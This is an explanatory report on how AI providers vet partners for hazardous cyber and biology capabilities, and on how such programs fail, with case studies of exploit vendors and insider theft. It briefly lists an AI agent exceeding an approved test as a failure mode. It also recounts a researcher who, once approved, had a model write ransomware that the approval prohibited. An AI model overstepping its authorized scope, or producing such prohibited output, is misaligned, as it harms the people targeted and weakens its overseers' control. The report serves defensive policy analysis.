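# How partner-vetting programs for hazardous AI capabilities can fail

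## How vetted access to hazardous AI capabilities works

In a vetted-access program, the owner of a hazardous capability, called the provider, gives it only to organizations or people it has checked. An organization it admits is called a partner. The idea is older than AI. US law lets only registered laboratories and cleared people hold the most dangerous pathogens and toxins, and exploit brokers, which buy and resell methods of breaking into software, say they check their customers first. In 2026 the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI were running such programs for models that can find and attack software flaws, and others for models that can help with dangerous biology. By June the leading AI laboratories were converging on selective access as a way to sell their most cyber-capable models while keeping control of them, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*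 (2026).

### Why providers check the user as well as the request

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is code or a method that uses it. Defenders routinely write exploits to prove that a flaw is real or to check whether a repair works. An attacker can request the same exploit in the same words, so one cannot tell the purpose of such dual-use work from the request alone.

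Under vetted access, a model's response to the same request can depend on the account making it. For example, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a guide for newly approved companies, suggests that they test their access by asking the model for a working demonstration of a known critical flaw in React, a widely used toolkit for building websites. If the approval and settings are right, the model will probably build it. If they are wrong, the model may decline and offer a tool that only detects the flaw.

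A provider that judged only the request would have to refuse or serve everyone who made it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company released Claude Fable 5, which blocks dual-use cyber work, to the general public and kept the less restricted Claude Mythos 5 for organizations it had checked. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the general principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Providers therefore use access tiers, each a level of permission with its own entry requirements and limits on use.

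A tier sometimes unlocks a whole model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, for instance, is available only in the company's upper tier and requires a separate approval. More often, a tier changes a setting on a model that other customers also use, so that it refuses less. Neither company expects the checks to catch everyone. OpenAI writes on its application form, *Request Daybreak Access*, that the checks "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they work in combination with its other safeguards.

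Anthropic did not plan to release its model Claude Mythos Preview generally. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to organizations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the program began on April 7, 2026 with 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and more than 40 other organizations. Anthropic added another 150 in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Glasswing members are now moving into the top tier of Anthropic's broader Cyber Verification Program.

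### Application and identity check

Suppose a small penetration-testing firm, which breaks into clients' systems with their permission to show where the defenses fail, wants fuller access to a model because the ones it uses stop halfway through a job. The firm has to apply, pass an identity check, sign a contract and receive credentials. Its use is then monitored, and its access is withdrawn if something goes wrong. Providers divide these steps somewhat differently (OpenAI lists the eligibility decision and the technical set-up as separate phases), but the order is much the same everywhere.

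The firm submits one application to Anthropic, through an administrator of the account in which it will use the model, and picks one of three tiers. The table gives the rules in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as they stood in early December 2026. In the table, red teaming means a simulated attack on an organization that has agreed to it. Multi-factor authentication requires proof of identity in addition to a password, and the phishing-resistant kind uses proof that a fake login page cannot capture, such as a physical security key. An API key is a secret string that a customer's software uses to log in to the model.

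| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted work | Incident response, malware analysis, building detection tools, confirming vulnerabilities | Authorized penetration testing, red teaming, development of exploits and offensive tools | Authorized testing of critical infrastructure such as power grids, flight systems and interbank transfers; research into the most severe techniques |
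| Applicants | Organizations and individuals | Organizations only | Organizations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Evidence beyond identity | A description of the security work | Proof of a security program or of a record in testing | Proof of authority to test such systems, and an account of what Red Team Access does not let the team do |
| Security controls | Multi-factor authentication; new API keys at least every seven days | Phishing-resistant authentication; new API keys at least every seven days; company-domain accounts; organization-controlled devices; limits on outbound network traffic; background checks | Everything in Red Team Access, plus single sign-on and managed devices with malware protection |
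| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Anthropic reserves Specialized Access, the top tier, for teams whose job is to carry out authorized attacks on critical systems, and it reviews each application for that tier with the US government. Operating a power grid does not by itself qualify a company, so Anthropic steers most grid operators to Defense Access.

The penetration testers want the middle tier, where the evidence Anthropic asks for depends on who is applying. An established testing firm needs one of the following in its own name: a recent credit for finding a flaw listed in CVE (the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities), authority to assign CVE numbers, full membership in the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, or a testing accreditation. A smaller firm with none of these must produce a business registration at least a year old,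 public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted contract, report or client reference from the past 12 months. A company's in-house red team has to document the company's wider security program, name its leader and give its headcount, confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, and show certificates, published work or a redacted report. Anthropic prefers evidence it can look up independently, and a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough.

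For the identity check, an organization supplies its legal name, address and registration number. An individual needs a physical government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. OpenAI uses Persona, an identity-verification company, for this step. Persona emails the organization's contact a "Know Your Business" request. OpenAI then runs its own checks of eligibility and suitability.

Suitability is harder to judge than identity, because a firm can be exactly who it claims to be and still be too risky to approve. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* page, from October 2026, lists what the company weighs. Besides the tier and whether it can verify the applicant, Anthropic considers the applicant's main business and its legal environment, including the risk that someone could divert the capability or compel the applicant to share access. It also considers who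 the work is ultimately for, and takes more care with organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law-enforcement customers.

An applicant that requests an upper tier but qualifies only for a lower one gets the lower tier while the review continues. A refused applicant can reapply after seven days.

### The contract

Approval comes with terms, which OpenAI has published in some detail for its own program. The program began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak, though OpenAI describes the two as the same program. It has a lower tier, Daybreak Blue, and an upper tier, Daybreak Red. The terms are in the Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum, in the version on OpenAI's site in August 2026.

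Under the addendum, a customer may use the program only for "legitimate, defensive, and authorized security purposes", and only through its own personnel. Defensive work here includes authorized security testing, malware analysis and planning red-team exercises, as long as nobody targets live systems without permission or passes on usable help for an attack. OpenAI prohibits unauthorized access, credential theft, data theft, denial-of-service attacks and helping sanctioned entities.

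A second group of clauses covers the credentials that let users into the system: the customer's organization ID, its API keys and the individual user accounts that OpenAI has approved. The customer may give access only to staff with a valid need for it. It may never share the credentials with third parties, and it needs OpenAI's prior written consent to share or sell the capabilities they give access to. The customer is also responsible for everything that happens under those credentials.

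A customer must tell OpenAI in writing when anything in its application stops being true. Failing to do so is a material breach, as is making a false statement in the application. The customer must also immediately report any unauthorized use of its credentials, or any use outside the approved purposes, that it knows of or reasonably suspects.

The customer also gives OpenAI an indemnity, a promise to cover its losses. If someone uses the credentials in breach of the addendum and a third party wins damages from OpenAI, the customer pays the damages and legal fees. The liability limits in the customer's main agreement do not apply. Government bodies that cannot lawfully accept such a clause are exempt. The wording is not confined to the customer's own staff, so on its face it could cover misuse by a thief with a stolen key. This open-ended risk gives a small penetration-testing firm a strong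 reason to protect its keys.

The firm's more immediate difficulty is that it works for clients. OpenAI's guidance from late November lets approved customers test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorization, but forbids resale, embedding the capability in a product, and any use by outside customers. The company's onboarding guide also excludes security services that a customer offers externally, so a business that depends on them would have to ask about a separate partner program. Anthropic also restricts client work, but firms can apply for permission to do it. Every tier covers only work on the applicant's own code, products and infrastructure, so the firm must apply a second time to use the model for clients. It can get approval for a managed service, in which its own staff run the model and review the results before the client receives them. A company officer must sign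 off, and each new service needs its own approval. Anthropic can remove a firm that serves clients without approval.

Partners also attest at this stage that they meet Anthropic's security controls. An attestation is the partner's own signed statement, and it proves little unless somebody checks it. In the middle tier, for example, the partner attests that it runs background checks on its own people.

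### Credentials

On most products, an administrator at the approved organization must assign the access to particular people or projects before anyone can use it, so the organization, rather than the provider, chooses the individual users. With Red Team Access, the firm's administrator can add testers later without a new application, as long as they belong to the team the firm named and meet the security requirements. On Anthropic's developer console, every administrator counts toward the 75-user cap, and if the organization exceeds it, all of its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit.

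Even after an administrator has granted the reduced refusals, OpenAI's standard safeguards apply by default. In OpenAI's coding application, the user turns on the reduced refusals with a switch before making a request. Customers with Daybreak Red must enforce single sign-on, which routes every login through their own identity system. By default, OpenAI also accepts API requests for GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses the customer has registered. Individuals, who can apply only for Daybreak Blue, need a physical security key.

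API keys are the weak point in any such scheme because anyone who has a key can log in. Anthropic is trying to get rid of them, and its *Workload Identity Federation* describes the replacement. The customer's own identity system signs a statement about which program is calling. Anthropic checks the signature against rules the customer has set, then issues a token that expires in minutes, so a thief who copies it has very little time to use it. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will no longer allow API keys and will require phishing-resistant authentication. Anthropic's rules for the two upper tiers conflict. Applicants attest that they replace their API keys at least every seven days, but the set-up instructions for the developer console require them to turn API keys off, which is the safer option.

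### Monitored use and withdrawal

Approved users still face limits. In every tier, Anthropic prohibits uses including the mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. Classifiers, automated systems that label traffic as acceptable or suspicious, still run with settings that depend on the tier, and by default people review what is flagged. Anthropic keeps customers' prompts and outputs for this purpose, though some exempt organizations can use the program with zero data retention, meaning that Anthropic stores neither.

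How much a tier loosens safeguards also depends on the model, so an organization admitted to a tier may not get the same freedom on the next model. At OpenAI, Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but the newer GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards unless the user's organization holds Daybreak Red and has it enabled.

Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw a partner's access at any time, at its sole discretion, if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI may suspend or terminate access without a refund, demand more documents, or attach new conditions. It also gave existing individual users until October 1, 2026 to adopt a hardware key or lose access.

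### Hosted access and copies

A provider can withdraw access only because partners never receive a copy of the model. Partners in both programs have hosted access, which means they send prompts to a model running on computers that belong to the provider or a cloud company, and receive its answers. The provider can therefore screen and record each request, tighten a limit or close the account.

Handing over a copy would mean giving the partner the model's weights, the file of numbers that training produces. The partner could then run the model offline on its own machines, remove safeguards, and make more copies. The developer could monitor only what the partner chose to report, and could withdraw access only by asking the partner to delete the file. Laboratories that work with select agents, the pathogens and toxins under US registration rules, are in a somewhat similar position because they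 store the material themselves.

Hosting a model makes monitoring possible but doesn't guarantee it. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several developers, does not yet support human review of automated flags. Anthropic therefore limits the Cyber Verification Program there to organizations already exempt from data retention. This has the somewhat perverse effect of restricting the program on Bedrock to customers whose traffic Anthropic does not store.

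A provider can restrict access further than ordinary hosting does by building the model into a product that users cannot prompt. In August 2026 Anthropic argued that the riskiest behavior occurs when a user has direct access to a model and can try to steer it. It has built Mythos 5 into a code scanner, and is working with partners on other products, in which the user receives a suggested patch or an alert and cannot ask for an exploit. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells these products, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes, since a user who cannot prompt the model has far fewer ways to misdirect it. The penetration testers, however, need the outputs that such a product withholds. No form of hosting lets the provider control an output once the partner has it, because an exploit that the model writes is an ordinary file on the partner's disk.

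### The same stages in biology

Life-science programs follow the same pattern. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires an institution to show its identity, that the person applying has authority to do so, and that the research fits its mission, as developing a diagnostic test would for a hospital. Approved uses also include vaccine development, public-health work, genomics and supervised teaching. The program covers OpenAI's general models. GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable model for biology, has a separate application.

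The terms on termination and indemnity closely resemble those for cybersecurity, but OpenAI sets more detailed requirements for how applicants oversee their own staff. An applicant warrants that it has channels for reporting misconduct, basic controls against insider threats (such as periodic access reviews and, where appropriate, background checks), and a named person responsible for overseeing use of the program. It must report suspected misuse or unauthorized access within 24 hours, while the deadline in the cybersecurity addendum is just "immediately".

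In another limited program, for life-science research, OpenAI lets its models answer questions on dual-use topics in more detail but still blocks anything associated with weaponization. Anthropic also offers its strongest model for biology research, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, only to vetted organizations. It handles biology and cybersecurity access separately, so a partner with the highest cybersecurity tier is still subject to the ordinary safeguards when it asks about pathogens.

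### Where each kind of failure enters

At each stage, the provider relies on something it cannot fully see, and the known ways a program fails can be grouped by the stage where they arise.

- Application and identity check: the provider admits the wrong organization, because the evidence is false, or because it is true and says little about what the applicant will do.
- Contract: partners attest to controls they do not have, or fail to report incidents, and nobody inspects. Scope creep, the gradual spread of access or use beyond what the provider first approved, belongs here as well, since the contract is where the two sides fix the scope.
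- Credentials: an insider whom the partner has properly authorized misuses the access, or an outsider breaks into the partner's systems and steals it.
- Monitored use: the volume of traffic outruns the classifiers and the reviewers, or an AI agent that is carrying out an approved test goes beyond it.
- Withdrawal: the provider closes the account, but copies of the model or the findings it produced are already somewhere else.

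## Admitting the wrong organization

A provider reviewing an application can mistakenly admit an organization that will misuse the capability or refuse one that would have used it for protection. Better evidence can reduce both errors, but stricter standards alone keep out more defenders as well as more attackers.

### The arithmetic of admission

Suppose 10,000 organizations apply and 1 percent of them are bad. The provider's vetting stops 90 percent of the bad applicants and wrongly refuses 10 percent of the good ones. These figures are hypothetical.

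| | Bad | Good | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |
| Admitted | 10 | 8,910 | 8,920 |
| Refused | 90 | 990 | 1,080 |

The provider admits 10 bad applicants and refuses 90, but it also refuses 990 good ones, or 11 for each bad one it stops. Only about 8 percent of the refused organizations are bad, so a refusal is weak evidence against an organization.

The ratio is this lopsided because bad applicants are rare. If only 10 of the 10,000 applicants were bad, the same vetting would refuse 999 good applicants while stopping 9 bad ones, a ratio of 111 to 1.

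Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm each error does. The vetting in the table is better than admitting everyone if one bad admission does more than 11 times the harm of one wrongful refusal. That is probably true by a wide margin for a model that can write working exploits. Stricter vetting is harder to justify. Suppose the provider could stop 99 of the 100 bad applicants by refusing 30 percent of the good ones. It would stop 9 more bad applicants than the vetting in the table and refuse 1,980 more good ones, or 220 for each additional bad applicant stopped. That might be reasonable for tools that can attack a power grid and unreasonable for help with malware analysis, which is a decent argument for tiers with different entry requirements.

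The calculation also assumes that everyone applies only once. Anthropic lets a refused applicant reapply after seven days. If each attempt had an independent 10 percent chance of success, a bad applicant would have about a 52 percent chance of being admitted within seven attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, since the same weak evidence should fail again, but an applicant can learn from a refusal what evidence to provide next time.

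A provider cannot easily measure how often it admits bad partners or loses good ones. It learns of a bad admission only if somebody catches the partner, and a good applicant who gives up leaves little trace. Individual cases are suggestive at best. Helton (2026), a security researcher, describes one in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. In April 2026, Anthropic's coding tool blocked him from looking into configuration options in Git, a common tool for tracking changes to code. He applied to the Cyber Verification Program and was approved a few days later. The approval still prohibited uses such as writing ransomware, but he then had the model write some.

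Helton was an honest applicant, but it worried him that the vetting "wasn't exactly robust" enough to keep out a dishonest one, and that the condition attached to his approval had no force. Anthropic has since reserved exploit development for organizations that can document their work.

### What vetting can establish

An identity check ties an account to a real person or company. A business registration shows only that someone filed the paperwork, but requiring it to be a minimum age, such as the one year Anthropic requires of small testing firms, makes a front company slower to set up. Reputation is better evidence because it is hard to fake. Earning public credit for finding a serious flaw usually takes skill and months of work.

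Background checks cover an applicant's past but do not reveal what it intends, and their findings become outdated when a company changes owners or runs short of money. They also examine only the applicant, so a registered, reputable and sincere consultancy can pass them and still give its results to a client the provider has never heard of.

Banks have the same trouble with new customers. Helton compares Anthropic's program with the US "know your customer" rules, under which a bank verifies who the customer is, works out what normal account activity should look like, and examines risky customers more closely. Knowing what is normal helps mainly after the account is open, when the bank can notice unusual activity. An AI provider that hosts its model can watch for unusual activity in a similar way. A company that sells software outright mostly cannot, which is one reason to be careful in applying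 the two cases below to AI.

### Hacking Team and Netragard

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold Remote Control System, software that let police forces and intelligence agencies infect a phone or computer, copy its files, read its email and record conversations. Its public policy was to sell only to governments, comply with international blacklists and investigate reports of abuse. In July 2015 hackers published about 400 gigabytes of the company's emails and documents, which let outsiders check whether it had followed that policy.

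The Intercept (2015) found that Hacking Team had government customers in Ethiopia, Bahrain, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Morocco, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Sudan, Azerbaijan and Turkey. Privacy International's *Eight things we know so far from the Hacking Team hack* put the total at 45 countries or more.

Hacking Team sold only to governments, with rare exceptions. As a form of vetting, the law firm Bird & Bird analyzed twice a year which countries Italian law allowed the company to sell to. The lawyers also summarized the concerns of human rights groups, but said they were not assessing those concerns legally. When Hacking Team asked about Bahrain in 2013, the lawyers found no legal bar and noted that the European Union and others had observed violations of free expression there. Bahrain's defense ministry bought the software that year. The legal review seems to have been competent, but it covered only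 whether a sale was lawful.

Hacking Team's dealings with Ethiopia show how the company handled evidence of misuse after a sale. Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, traced attacks on Ethiopian journalists living in the United States to the company's software. Hacking Team suspended the account and emailed its contact at the Ethiopian security agency for an explanation. The agency replied that one target, the managing director of a television network, was a terrorist leader. Hacking Team's chief operating officer wrote that the agency seemed to be complying with its own law. Other executives were angrier about the agency's clumsiness, which had exposed the product. The chief operating officer leaned toward closing the account but observed that "700k is a relevant sum". The executives reinstated the license, and in May 2015 the company proposed a new contract with more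 training and supervision.

Wong (2015), writing to the company for Human Rights Watch, said that the leaked material showed no sign of meaningful steps to investigate or stop the abuse. Hacking Team (2015) replied that it had suspended Ethiopia in 2014 and ended the relationship earlier in 2015, and that the leak was partial and left out phone calls and meetings. The point about the leak is fair, but a contract proposal in May is hard to reconcile with much of a break. The chief executive, David Vincenzetti, also maintained that the company had dropped Ethiopia, Sudan and Russia voluntarily. Sudan's intelligence service had paid €960,000 in 2012, and Hacking Team cut off service in November 2014, five months after a United Nations sanctions panel began making inquiries.

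Hacking Team sometimes sold its surveillance software through intermediaries rather than directly to the final user. It sold to Moroccan agencies through a company in the United Arab Emirates. Privacy International reported that another surveillance company, NICE Systems, appeared to have resold the software to Azerbaijan, Uzbekistan and Denmark.

Hacking Team was also a customer that somebody else had vetted. It bought exploits from outside suppliers, including Netragard, a US penetration-testing firm that also ran a brokerage called the Exploit Acquisition Program. Tsyrklevich (2015), in *Hacking Team*, reconstructed the relationship from the leaked emails. The program was supposedly open only to buyers based in the United States, but Hacking Team bought through an American company, CICOM USA, with Netragard's knowledge and agreement. After Hacking Team fell out with CICOM, Netragard dealt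 with Hacking Team directly. Netragard's chief executive, Adriel Desautels, wrote that he understood who Hacking Team's customers were and was "comfortable working with you directly". Tsyrklevich dates this email to March 2015, while Lemos (2015), in *Hacking Team Leak Could Lead to Policies Curtailing Security Research*, dates it to 2013.

Netragard said it sold Hacking Team only one exploit, Threatpost reported. According to Tsyrklevich, the exploit attacked Adobe Reader, a document viewer, and sold for $80,500.

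Netragard closed the brokerage within days of the leak. The company wrote in *Exploit Acquisition Program Shut Down* that the breach proved it "could not sufficiently vet the ethics and intentions of new buyers". Desautels told Lemos that he had not known the full extent of Hacking Team's dealings and could not rely on the contracts he had. Netragard wanted regulation that would hold the final buyers accountable for what they did with an exploit, and said it would probably revive the program if that happened. Tsyrklevich notes that the program later restarted.

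Much of what a seller needed to know about Hacking Team was public. In 2012, Citizen Lab connected the company's software with the repression of activists in the United Arab Emirates. In 2014 it named 21 countries as likely customers, and Privacy International later confirmed all 21 from the leaked files. Netragard could have refused a buyer with that record. It had also already agreed to a way around its own rule on who could buy. The case shows a seller failing to act on what it could find out at least as much as it shows the limits of vetting.

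Anthropic addresses this problem by asking applicants who their work is ultimately for and by approving client services separately. This approach still relies on applicants to describe their clients truthfully, and on Anthropic to turn down business when those clients are unacceptable.

### Brute Ratel

Brute Ratel is a commercial tool that penetration testers use to control computers they have already broken into and test whether a client's defenders notice. Its maker, Chetan Nayak, released it in December 2020. By May 2022, he had about 350 customers and 480 users, who each paid $2,500 for a year, according to *When Pentest Tools Go Brutal*, a report by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks.

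Nayak checked buyers before he sold to them. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Brute Ratel*, a buyer needed an official business email address and domain and a work history his team could verify, and had to pay by bank wire so that the money came from an identifiable source. Nayak could cancel the license of anyone who misused the tool.

In mid-2022 Unit 42 reported finding Brute Ratel in malicious files, including one that none of 56 antivirus products had flagged. The packaging resembled the methods of APT29, a hacking group linked to Russian intelligence, but Unit 42 did not think this was enough to attribute the attack. Nayak responded on July 6 that he had revoked the licenses concerned. Help Net Security's *Threat actors exchange beacons for badgers to evade endpoint security* quotes him as saying that the culprits in this case were "not ransomware gangs" and that a confidentiality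 agreement prevented him from giving more detail. A week after his response, another security company, Sophos (2022), reported that the BlackCat ransomware group was using the tool.

SC Media's *Novel threat simulation tool increasingly exploited by hackers* gives two accounts of how the licenses reached hackers. Nayak blamed a leak by an aggrieved employee of a genuine customer. Vitali Kremez, chief executive of the security firm AdvIntel, said that former members of the Conti ransomware group had set up fake US companies to pass the verification. The admission check itself failed only if Kremez was right, though both accounts could be true of different licenses. Kremez's explanation is more worrying for anyone designing a vetting process, because a criminal group with some money can obtain a domain, a plausible history and a bank account, which were most of what Nayak asked for.

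Nayak did not say how many licenses he revoked, but even five would have been only about 1 percent of his users. A vendor can vet nearly all its customers correctly and still supply a ransomware group, which needs only one license to start.

The vetting may still have kept the tool scarce. In *The Phantom Menace*, Gallagher reviewed Sophos's detection data for September 2022 to March 2023 and found fewer than 20 unique detections of Brute Ratel outside security tests, compared with thousands for Cobalt Strike, an older tool of the same kind with many pirated copies in circulation. Sellers on criminal markets were asking $4,000 for a recent version of Brute Ratel, $1,000 more than Nayak charged. Gallagher thinks Nayak's anti-piracy efforts may have limited newer versions to criminals who could hide behind a front company. But he also offers explanations unrelated to vetting, and the data can't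 separate the causes. Some criminals disliked the interface, and most could get what they needed from a free copy of Cobalt Strike. A full copy of Brute Ratel also leaked in September 2022, which let security companies study it and improve their defenses.

### When the government picks the customers

Hacking Team, Netragard and Nayak each chose their own customers and made money by approving them. AI developers have the same conflict of interest. In June 2026, the US government took over part of the decision about who gets access to some new models.

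Early that month President Trump signed an executive order on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. He asked developers to give the government up to 30 days to assess such a model before release. Scientific American reported that he also asked them to work with his administration to "select trusted partners" for early access. The order described participation as voluntary.

Shortly after Anthropic unveiled Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using them, and Anthropic complied by taking both models offline for everyone. On June 26 the government allowed Mythos 5 to return for a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the administration had approved, about 20 at first, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026).

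Officials had grown concerned about attacks on critical networks after Anthropic warned earlier in the year how good its Mythos model was at finding software flaws. Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026) reports that they also disagreed with Anthropic about whether Fable 5 was safe to deploy. Fable 5 was less capable at cyber work than Mythos 5, yet it was still offline when Mythos 5 came back. This makes some sense if officials trusted a short list of known users more than safeguards on a model anyone could use.

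There is a reasonable case for giving a government some role in admission. It can check applicants against intelligence that companies never see, which might expose a fake US firm. It can also tell one provider about an applicant that another has refused. But the Commerce Department's rule in June was based on nationality, which is a crude guide to intent. Netragard's US-only rule failed because Hacking Team bought through an American company, and the criminals Kremez described registered in the United States to get around a similar restriction.

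OpenAI complied with the restriction but said it did not want government control of access to become "the long-term default". It described the preview as a temporary step toward wider release within weeks. It believed the model was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and did not cross the company's own risk threshold. It also acknowledged that it could not foresee every risk, especially if people combined the model with other tools, and gave this as a reason for a phased release.

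Some critics thought the restrictions were a mistake whoever imposed them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research on Fable 5 and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*. If he was right, the government was keeping a tool from defenders while attackers could use something equivalent. David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, warned that restricting access could undercut the president's strategy for staying ahead of China, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). But he conceded that the warnings about Mythos had some truth.

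Others objected to how officials were deciding. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress, complained that the administration was choosing company by company with "No law. No process. No oversight." Favoritism is a plausible risk. The Pentagon had already designated Anthropic a national security risk after the company raised ethical concerns about the use of AI in war, and Anthropic was fighting the government in court while negotiating over its models.

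A list of 20 customers is an extreme choice by the earlier arithmetic. If 10,000 organizations wanted access and the 20 admitted were all good, the government would stop all 100 bad applicants but turn away 9,880 good ones, about 99 for each bad one stopped. This may be sensible as a brief precaution, but as a lasting policy it would leave nearly every defender without the model.

The restriction on GPT-5.6 was brief, and the administration cleared the model for a broad launch on July 8. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning policy institute, argued that the clearance formalized government approval of releases. In mid-July, CNBC cited two people who said the administration was now dictating which organizations could use the newest models. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating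 access to frontier AI models* (2026). Both statements can be literally true, because approving a customer is different from approving a release.

By then companies badly wanted to become trusted partners, but The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* reported that people outside the administration were unclear about the program. The administration completed its framework for reviewing models on August 1 and discussed it with the companies three days later. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the administration had no plans to publish it. One detail that did become public was that the plan exempted lower-cost open models, according to Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*.

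The one real advantage of keeping vetting criteria secret is that a front company cannot tailor its documents to them. But secrecy also prevents good applicants from learning why they failed or correcting mistakes, and it prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat rivals alike. Anthropic publishes the evidence it accepts for each tier, and this seems to work. The government could probably do the same and keep only its intelligence sources secret.

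On September 1 the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, and the Commerce and Treasury departments to enforce a public-records request from August. The group wants information about the White House framework for testing AI models, the participating companies and the legal authority for the framework (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). It also asked for a preliminary injunction. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the framework was still unpublished nine days after the suit was filed.

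## Insiders at approved organizations

A provider that vets an organization learns little about the people who will use the capability. The organization picks these users, can add more after it is approved, and is mostly responsible for checking their backgrounds.

Small individual risks add up across a program. If each user had a hypothetical 0.1 percent chance of misusing the access in a given year, independently of everyone else, a partner with 75 users would have about a 7 percent chance of at least one misuse that year. A program with 200 such partners should expect about 15 misusers a year, even if every partner was as honest as it looked when it applied. Limiting each partner to 25 users would lower its chance to about 2.5 percent.

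Insiders cause harm for different reasons. Some deliberately take the capability to sell it. Others are trustworthy when they are cleared but change later, perhaps because of illness, debt or a grudge. Still others mean no harm but carelessly lend a login to a colleague in a hurry, or leave a working exploit in a folder that much of the company can open. These reasons can overlap, as with Peter Williams, who sold capabilities and by his own account had deteriorated over several years in the job.

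### Peter Williams and Trenchant

Trenchant, a unit of the US defense contractor L3Harris, finds software flaws and writes exploits for the US government and a few allies. By 2016, Peter Williams, an Australian, had joined one of the companies that became Trenchant. *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* (Uren, 2025) reports that he worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency, from around 2007 to the mid-2010s. When he became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, he had already been stealing from the company for two and a half years.

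Williams used his access to the company's secure network to steal at least eight exploit components from April 2022 to August 2025, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Columbia, in *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Only the US government and select allies were supposed to be able to buy the components, but he sold them to a Russian broker that openly advertises the Russian government as a customer. The contracts promised him up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, and he received $1.3 million.

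Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to the internet. This is a good defense against outsiders, but Williams had "super user" access, which let him see all activity, logs and data on the network, including the hacking tools. He copied code onto a portable hard drive at the offices in Washington and Sydney, according to Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025), which draws on the facts he admitted in court.

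Trenchant learned of the leak from the FBI, which warned the company in October 2024 that some of its code had reached a foreign broker, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*. Trenchant opened an internal investigation and put Williams, who had sold the code, in charge of the person conducting it. The investigation did not identify him as the seller and found no breach of the secure network, apart from a former employee who had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet.

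Early in 2025, Williams told a developer by video call that Trenchant was suspending him on suspicion of working for another firm. The company later fired the developer. Colleagues told him that the company suspected him of stealing Chrome exploits. He denied it, saying he worked only on iPhone exploits and had no access to any for Chrome. Prosecutors say Williams stood by while the developer took the blame.

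The FBI was meanwhile running its own investigation. In June 2025 Williams signed another contract, for $500,000, and delivered the code days before he met with agents. In an interview on July 2, he told them how an insider could most plausibly get code off the network, and he later admitted that this was his own method. On August 6 the agents showed him his contracts and payment receipts, and he confessed.

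Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets. In February 2026 Judge Loren AliKhan sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. Prosecutors put the company's loss at $35 million. That figure came from Williams, who had told the FBI that two of the eight tools were worth about that much. Zero Day reported that the court eventually ordered him to pay his former employers $10 million on top of an earlier $1.3 million. The $35 million estimate is therefore probably best read as an upper range for lost business, and it doesn't include the harm to anyone whose phone or computer the tools broke into.

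### Where the stolen tools went

No public document connects a specific attack to any of the eight components. When Williams pleaded guilty, US Attorney Jeanine Pirro said that foreign hackers had obtained exploits that were "likely used against numerous unsuspecting victims", according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. On the day of the sentencing, the Treasury sanctioned the broker, Operation Zero, and stated that Operation Zero had sold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorized user (announcement reproduced in *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network for Theft and Sale*). Williams had seen signs of resale himself when he recognized that a South Korean broker was using code he had sold to the Russians, but he went on to sell the Russians at least one more tool.

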